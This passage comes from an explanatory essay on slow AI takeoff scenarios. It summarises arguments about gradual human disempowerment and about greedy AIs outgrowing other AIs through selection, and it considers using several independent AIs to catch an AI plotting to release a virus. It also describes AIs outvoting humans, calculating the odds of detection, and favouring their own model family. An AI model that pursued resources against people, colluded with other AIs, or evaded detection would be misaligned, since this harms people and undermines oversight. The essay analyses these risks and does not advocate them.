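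AIs could also ruin people without breaking property law, for example if high inflation wiped out their savings. A reader of *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs outvoting ten billion people to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. The AIs might pay for the oxygen of everyone already alive, but anyone born later would have to buy it. Salib and Goldstein leave open whether AIs should be able to vote, but this argument suggests the answer matters a great deal.

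### Could people lose control without an attack?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI tried to take it. AI would become better or cheaper than people in almost every role, including worker, decision-maker, artist and companion. Companies that replaced people would grow richer and use their money to win political and public support for replacing more people.

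Governments would change too. If a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike could soon force it to negotiate. If it gets 5 percent from those taxes and the rest from taxes on AI profits, it can ignore the strike. AI could also give the government far more influence over what its citizens think, making it harder for them to organize.

Making each AI do what its designers want would not solve this problem, because a company could still use obedient AIs to replace its workers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to slow the process but write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

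*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume, explicitly or not, uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while the economy still needed people, people would keep much of their bargaining power. Retired people show that a group can stop working and keep its political influence. However, retirees live among workers who expect to retire one day, whereas AIs would never expect to become human.

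Raymond Arnold's *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* is more pessimistic. Arnold grants many of the optimists' assumptions: the AIs are fairly nice, experiments on early ones are informative, defenses stop any AI that attempts a FOOM, and Earth starts out as a protected zone. He still guesses that most biological humans would die, die out or have to give up their humanity within 10 to 80 years.

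His reason is natural selection. AIs are easy to copy and modify, and some may try to acquire as many resources as possible. Those AIs would produce more descendants like themselves, and once the solar system's unused resources ran out, they would want the resources people had.

Suppose such AIs start with 1 percent of all AI wealth. If their wealth grows by 20 percent a year and that of other AIs by 10 percent, they will own half after about 53 years. If the rates are 100 and 50 percent, it takes about 16 years.

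This process isn't inevitable. A generous AI could reinvest just as much as a greedy one and help people later. A majority of AIs could also agree to limit the greedy ones while the greedy ones are still weak. Arnold accepts that such an agreement would solve the problem, but thinks the AIs would have to make it early. If they think and reproduce hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, a one-year delay could be enough for most of them to stop caring.

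He also thinks whatever enforced the agreement would have to stay stronger than every possible challenger. That would make it close to a singleton, a single ruling power, so even a world that starts with many AIs might need one to keep people safe in the long run.

One reader preferred to "muddle through", though without much confidence that it would work. Someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 could not have planned for everything that followed, and the reader thought that planning too far ahead could make the problem harder. Arnold says he is very uncertain.

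### What can people do with the extra time?

At the start of a slow takeoff, people own nearly everything and make all the laws. They can decide who will own the AIs and how to support people who can no longer earn a living. They can also test AI contracts on a small scale, see which rules the AIs break, and change those rules. These choices become harder to enforce as AIs take over more of the work, so a slow takeoff helps only if people act long before it ends.

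Having several AIs makes crimes easier to detect. In the virus example, the AI has a 40 percent chance of getting caught. If a second, independent AI is equally good at detecting the plot, that chance rises to 64 percent, and the AI no longer expects to gain from releasing the virus. But a second AI adds little if it is a copy that misses the same clues, or if it would benefit from the crime. Some AIs already favor members of their own model family, as seen in the experiments on AI norms.

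Rivalry also makes some problems worse. A company that keeps its human workers may lose customers to one that replaces them, and a country that limits its AIs may fall behind one that doesn't. Each might prefer that everyone hold back, but none can bring that about alone. A single AI that wanted to leave people enough land to live on could do so. Competing AIs might all want the same thing, but any that left valuable land unused would be at a disadvantage unless the others did the same.
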